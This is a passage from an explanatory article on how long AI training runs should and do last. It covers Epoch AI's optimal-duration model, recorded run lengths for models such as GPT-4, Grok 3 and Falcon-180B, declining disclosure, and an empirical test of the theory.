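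But reuse can work well for a developer with a narrower aim. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an existing model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. In a test with a smaller model, more of this extra pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning.

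Assuming a fixed method is therefore reasonable for pretraining but not for a model's whole development. A lab can apply this year's post-training methods to last year's base model, and may keep doing so for longer than 8.0 months. The 14.5-month figure is too high for pretraining, because Rerun and the experiments by Liew and Kato both suggest that a half-trained model does not get the full benefit of new methods.

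### Developers who cannot get better chips

Export controls, a lack of money or a need for secrecy can limit a developer to the chips it already has. Hardware progress then gives it no reason to wait, and the basic formula becomes L = 1/g_S. The 2022 rate of software progress gives an optimal run of 22 months, and a threefold yearly improvement gives 11 months. These figures follow from Epoch's rates, but Epoch did not publish this scenario. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly improvement, which would make the optimum less than seven months.

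Losing access to new chips adds only about three months to a developer's limit at the threefold rate. The developer still benefits from waiting for better algorithms, as long as it learns of them. If rival labs keep their methods secret, it must find its own, and its experiments will have to share chips with the training run.

If the developer can also improve its method during the run, Epoch's model sets no limit on the run's length. Waiting would bring neither better hardware nor any method that the developer could not add later, so it should start immediately and train until the deadline. A secret project with a fixed stock of chips comes closest to this extreme case, so it has the strongest reason to train for years. How long it could usefully continue would depend on how well new methods work when added to a half-trained model.

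## How long do real training runs last?

The largest training runs on record each took about three months. Epoch AI lists run lengths for about 185 notable models that came out between 2010 and July 2025. More than three-quarters of these runs lasted 30 days or less, and only eight lasted more than 100 days. Some of the best-known examples are:

| Model | Developer | Published | Run length | Compute |
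|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | December 2019 | 296 days | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 days | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
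| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 days | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Newer models have replaced all eight. Some entries date from 2023 or earlier, and even the latest is well over a year old.

Six models in Epoch's list used more than 10²⁵ FLOP: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 3, Mistral Large and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. All six runs took between 89 and 104 days. Some of these figures are estimates, and Epoch elsewhere puts the Llama 3.1 run at around two months. Still, xAI used about 17 times as much compute for Grok 3 as OpenAI used for GPT-4, apparently without training for longer.

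Most of the longest language model training runs come from developers that had less computing power. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days on 4,096 chips. ByteDance used almost the same amount of compute to train a model called MegaScale in 21 days. LG trained EXAONE 4.0 for six weeks longer than xAI trained Grok 3, with less than 1 percent of the compute. Epoch's basic model does not predict this pattern, because its optimal run length does not depend on the size of the budget.

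One of the long entries looks wrong. Epoch AI gives 272 days for DreamerV3, a system that learned to play many games. But *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft in 17 GPU days, or 17 days on a single chip. The researchers trained a separate agent for each task and repeated the Minecraft training 40 times. Since 272 is 16 times 17, the entry may be a total for several runs or chips.

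### What a run length leaves out

Berner and colleagues date OpenAI Five's training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, which is 296 days, but they write that the system trained for only 180 of those days because the team had to restart it several times and sometimes went back to an earlier version. The 296-day figure is the relevant one for Epoch's argument, since chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is interrupted.

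Interruptions also affect language models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes sudden jumps in the model's error during pretraining. When one occurred, the system automatically rewound training a short way and continued in a more stable mode, in which training took about 20 percent longer. DeepSeek says the overall slowdown was negligible, but a less fortunate developer could lose weeks that would not show up in a count of training tokens.

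Recorded run lengths for language models usually cover pretraining but not the reinforcement learning that follows, which has become more elaborate. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. Nvidia did much the same with more than ten specialists, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Developers can train specialists side by side, so the extra models add more compute than calendar time, but this final stage of training can't start until the specialists are finished.

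Nvidia pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens, including fresh computer code collected up to 30 September 2025, and published its report in June 2026. If the fresh code was in the data from the start, the whole process, from pretraining through reinforcement learning, took at most about nine months.

Training length is harder to measure when a model is fine-tuned from an existing one, and Epoch AI leaves such models out of its long-term trend. For Cursor's Composer 2, for example, counting from the day Cursor started would miss most of the training, while counting from the start of the original model's training would give a length that neither Cursor nor the original developer had planned.

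### How few developers disclose it

Epoch's list contains 30 models from 2022, 28 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 3 from the first seven months of 2025. Its most recent OpenAI model is GPT-4, its most recent Google language model is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and it includes no Anthropic models. The public record of run lengths for the three companies that now lead the field therefore ends in 2023.

Developers who release their models openly rarely give a full account either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. Only two releases met the criterion for disclosing how long development took. The criteria are strict, and some reports gave chip hours or compute budgets without enough detail to earn credit. But disclosure has also declined at some companies.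 DeepSeek's first three releases in the audit each scored 6 out of 24, and its scores then fell to 5, 4 and 3.

DeepSeek reports the tokens, batch sizes and learning rates it used to pretrain its V4 models, but not the days or chip hours. The larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would have taken four weeks on 10,000 chips or three months on 3,000. Outsiders can't tell which is closer without knowing the number of chips.

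### Are runs getting longer?

Training runs have grown longer, at a rate that depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.2x a year since 2010 among notable models of all kinds, and 1.4x a year (90 percent interval: 1.3x to 1.5x) since 2020 among frontier language models. The frontier estimate uses 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it came out.

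If frontier training runs keep getting longer by a factor of 1.4 each year, they will reach Epoch's revised limit of 8.6 months in May 2027. The 90 percent interval, which allows for uncertainty in both the trend and the limit, is August 2025 to September 2029.

The largest runs have not followed this trend. GPT-4 came out in early 2023 after 95 days of training, and growth of 1.4x a year from there would have led to runs of about six months by early 2025. Grok 3 came out then, after 90 days of training. If run lengths grew at the same rate from Grok 3, they would not reach 8.6 months until spring 2028. The growth since 2020 may mostly reflect a single change, from runs of a few weeks to runs of about three months, and the lengthening may have already stopped, but six models are too few to settle this.

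The limit could also be lower than 15 months. For a lab with a growing budget, current rates of progress gave a limit of about 6.4 months, which Epoch's trend line for run length would have crossed in mid-2026.

It would matter if training runs stopped getting longer, because longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, each year since 2018 the chips used in the largest runs became 1.41 times as fast, their number grew 1.69-fold, and training time grew 1.53-fold. Because these factors multiply, dividing the growth in proportion to their logarithms gives each one's fair share, which is roughly a quarter for faster chips, two-fifths for more chips and a third for longer training.

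Without longer runs, compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's draft analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020, and that it would have grown 3.2x a year if every run had lasted the same time. Over three years, compute would grow about 110x at the higher rate and about 33x at the lower one. The 3.2x figure is uncertain because only 19 of the 42 frontier models had estimates of both compute and run length. Multiplying the growth in chip speed by the growth in chip numbers since 2018 gives an even lower rate of 2.4x a year.

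Developers could respond by building large chip clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the draft estimates that the world's total Nvidia computing power grows by about 2.3x a year. A lab whose runs grow faster than that must take a larger share of the world's chips each year, which it cannot do forever.

### A test against past runs

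In spring 2023 a student in a mentorship programme between Epoch and the Harvard AI Safety Team checked the theory against data on real training runs. The resulting article, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), started from 746 runs. Only 95 were usable, mainly because the others had no recorded length.

The student compared these runs with four limits from Epoch's model, using an updated rate of algorithmic progress. The limit was 42.6 months if only hardware improves, 9.96 months if hardware and algorithms improve, 9.12 months if hardware improves and budgets grow, and 5.4 months if all three happen. The longest run in the data lasted 4,320 hours, or 180 days, and exceeded only the 5.4-month limit.

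That run dates from 2019 and matches the 180 days of actual training for OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five took 9.7 calendar months in total, which also exceeds the 9.12-month limit and comes close to the next one up. But it is an imperfect counterexample, because the two limits it exceeds assume that the developer buys all its chips at the start, whereas OpenAI varied the number of machines about threefold during the run. OpenAI also kept changing the training method.

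The student then checked whether developers choose run lengths the way the model describes. The chips were on average 2.54 years old at the time of the run, so developers got about half the computing speed per dollar of the newest chips. If developers traded training time against better chips, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which the data included just four runs.

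Longer runs also delivered much more compute per dollar of hardware, partly because a chip that runs for longer does more work. Most developers could therefore have got more compute for their money by training for longer, but chose not to.

The student also wrote to many AI researchers, most of whom did not reply or could not discuss the matter. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that progress in chips and algorithms was too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs around it. They also claimed, second-hand, that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through.

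After about 50 hours of work, the student was more than 95 percent confident that Epoch's model misdescribes how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85 percent confident that this would remain true. The student still considered the limits plausible, but suggested a rough cap of six months instead, simply because no run in the data had lasted longer. Extending the trend in each year's longest run gave a maximum of 6.6 months for 2030.

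This is good evidence about ordinary research projects but weaker evidence about frontier labs. The student found the same patterns when looking only at runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, but GPT-3 had used about 3,000 times that much. The cost comparisons also left out every run on Google's own chips, because Google rents them out rather than selling them. And a university group that uses whatever chips it already has is a poor guide to how a company decides when to spend a billion dollars.

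In the public data, no later run on Epoch's list exceeded the six-month cap, apart from the doubtful DreamerV3 entry. Falcon-180B matched the cap at 180 days.

Sevilla replied to the test after Meta had released Llama 3. By then, Epoch had better data showing that run lengths had grown about 30 percent a year over the previous decade. Large runs often took up to 90 days, so a simple extrapolation gave runs of nine months by the end of the 2020s. He still considered the original argument coherent and a compelling upper bound. He expected a limit of around a year to be "roughly binding" as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, but he thought the disadvantage of releasing a model late mattered more in practice.

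### Why do labs stop so early?

On the x · e^(1−x) curve, a three-month run achieves about 45 percent of the best possible result at the 2022 rates of progress, and 67 percent at the 2025 rates. Even at the newer rates, a lab that cared only about getting the most effective compute from a fixed budget by a fixed date would have trained for nearly three times as long, so something other than Epoch's trade-off must be keeping runs short.

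Competition is the most likely explanation. Epoch AI says runs rarely exceed six months because no lab wants to release a model that is already outdated. By the estimate given earlier, a lab in a close race would do best to stop after about 4.4 months, which is much closer to how long the largest developers train. Labs also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, and they may have had enough chips to finish in three months.

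One version of Epoch's model comes close to the observed lengths. It assumes that budgets grow quickly and that a lab cannot add chips during a run. At recent growth rates, it gives a limit of about five months, and a three-month run achieves 90 percent of the best result. Epoch thinks labs can add chips during a run, which would give them less reason to stop so early.

The recorded training times fit Epoch's upper limit, but they would also fit almost any theory in which training takes weeks or months. In 2022 Besiroglu thought past runs were already close to the lengths the analysis favoured. Yet DeepMind had trained Gopher for 38 days and Google had trained PaLM for 64, while even the strictest limit, correctly calculated, was 6.5 months. Those runs would have looked much closer to the limit if it had been the erroneous 2.5 months.

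Among the models in Epoch's list, total training compute has depended far more on how much computing power a lab used than on how long it trained. Grok 3 used the most compute of any model in the list, though its run lasted an unremarkable 90 days. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 trained for longer and used about a hundredth as much.

Runs that approached the limit would provide stronger evidence. If frontier runs lengthened to seven or eight months and then stopped getting longer, while chips and budgets kept growing, Epoch's trade-off would be a good candidate for the cause. A slowdown in algorithmic progress would provide another test, because labs near the limit would respond by training for longer if the theory is right.
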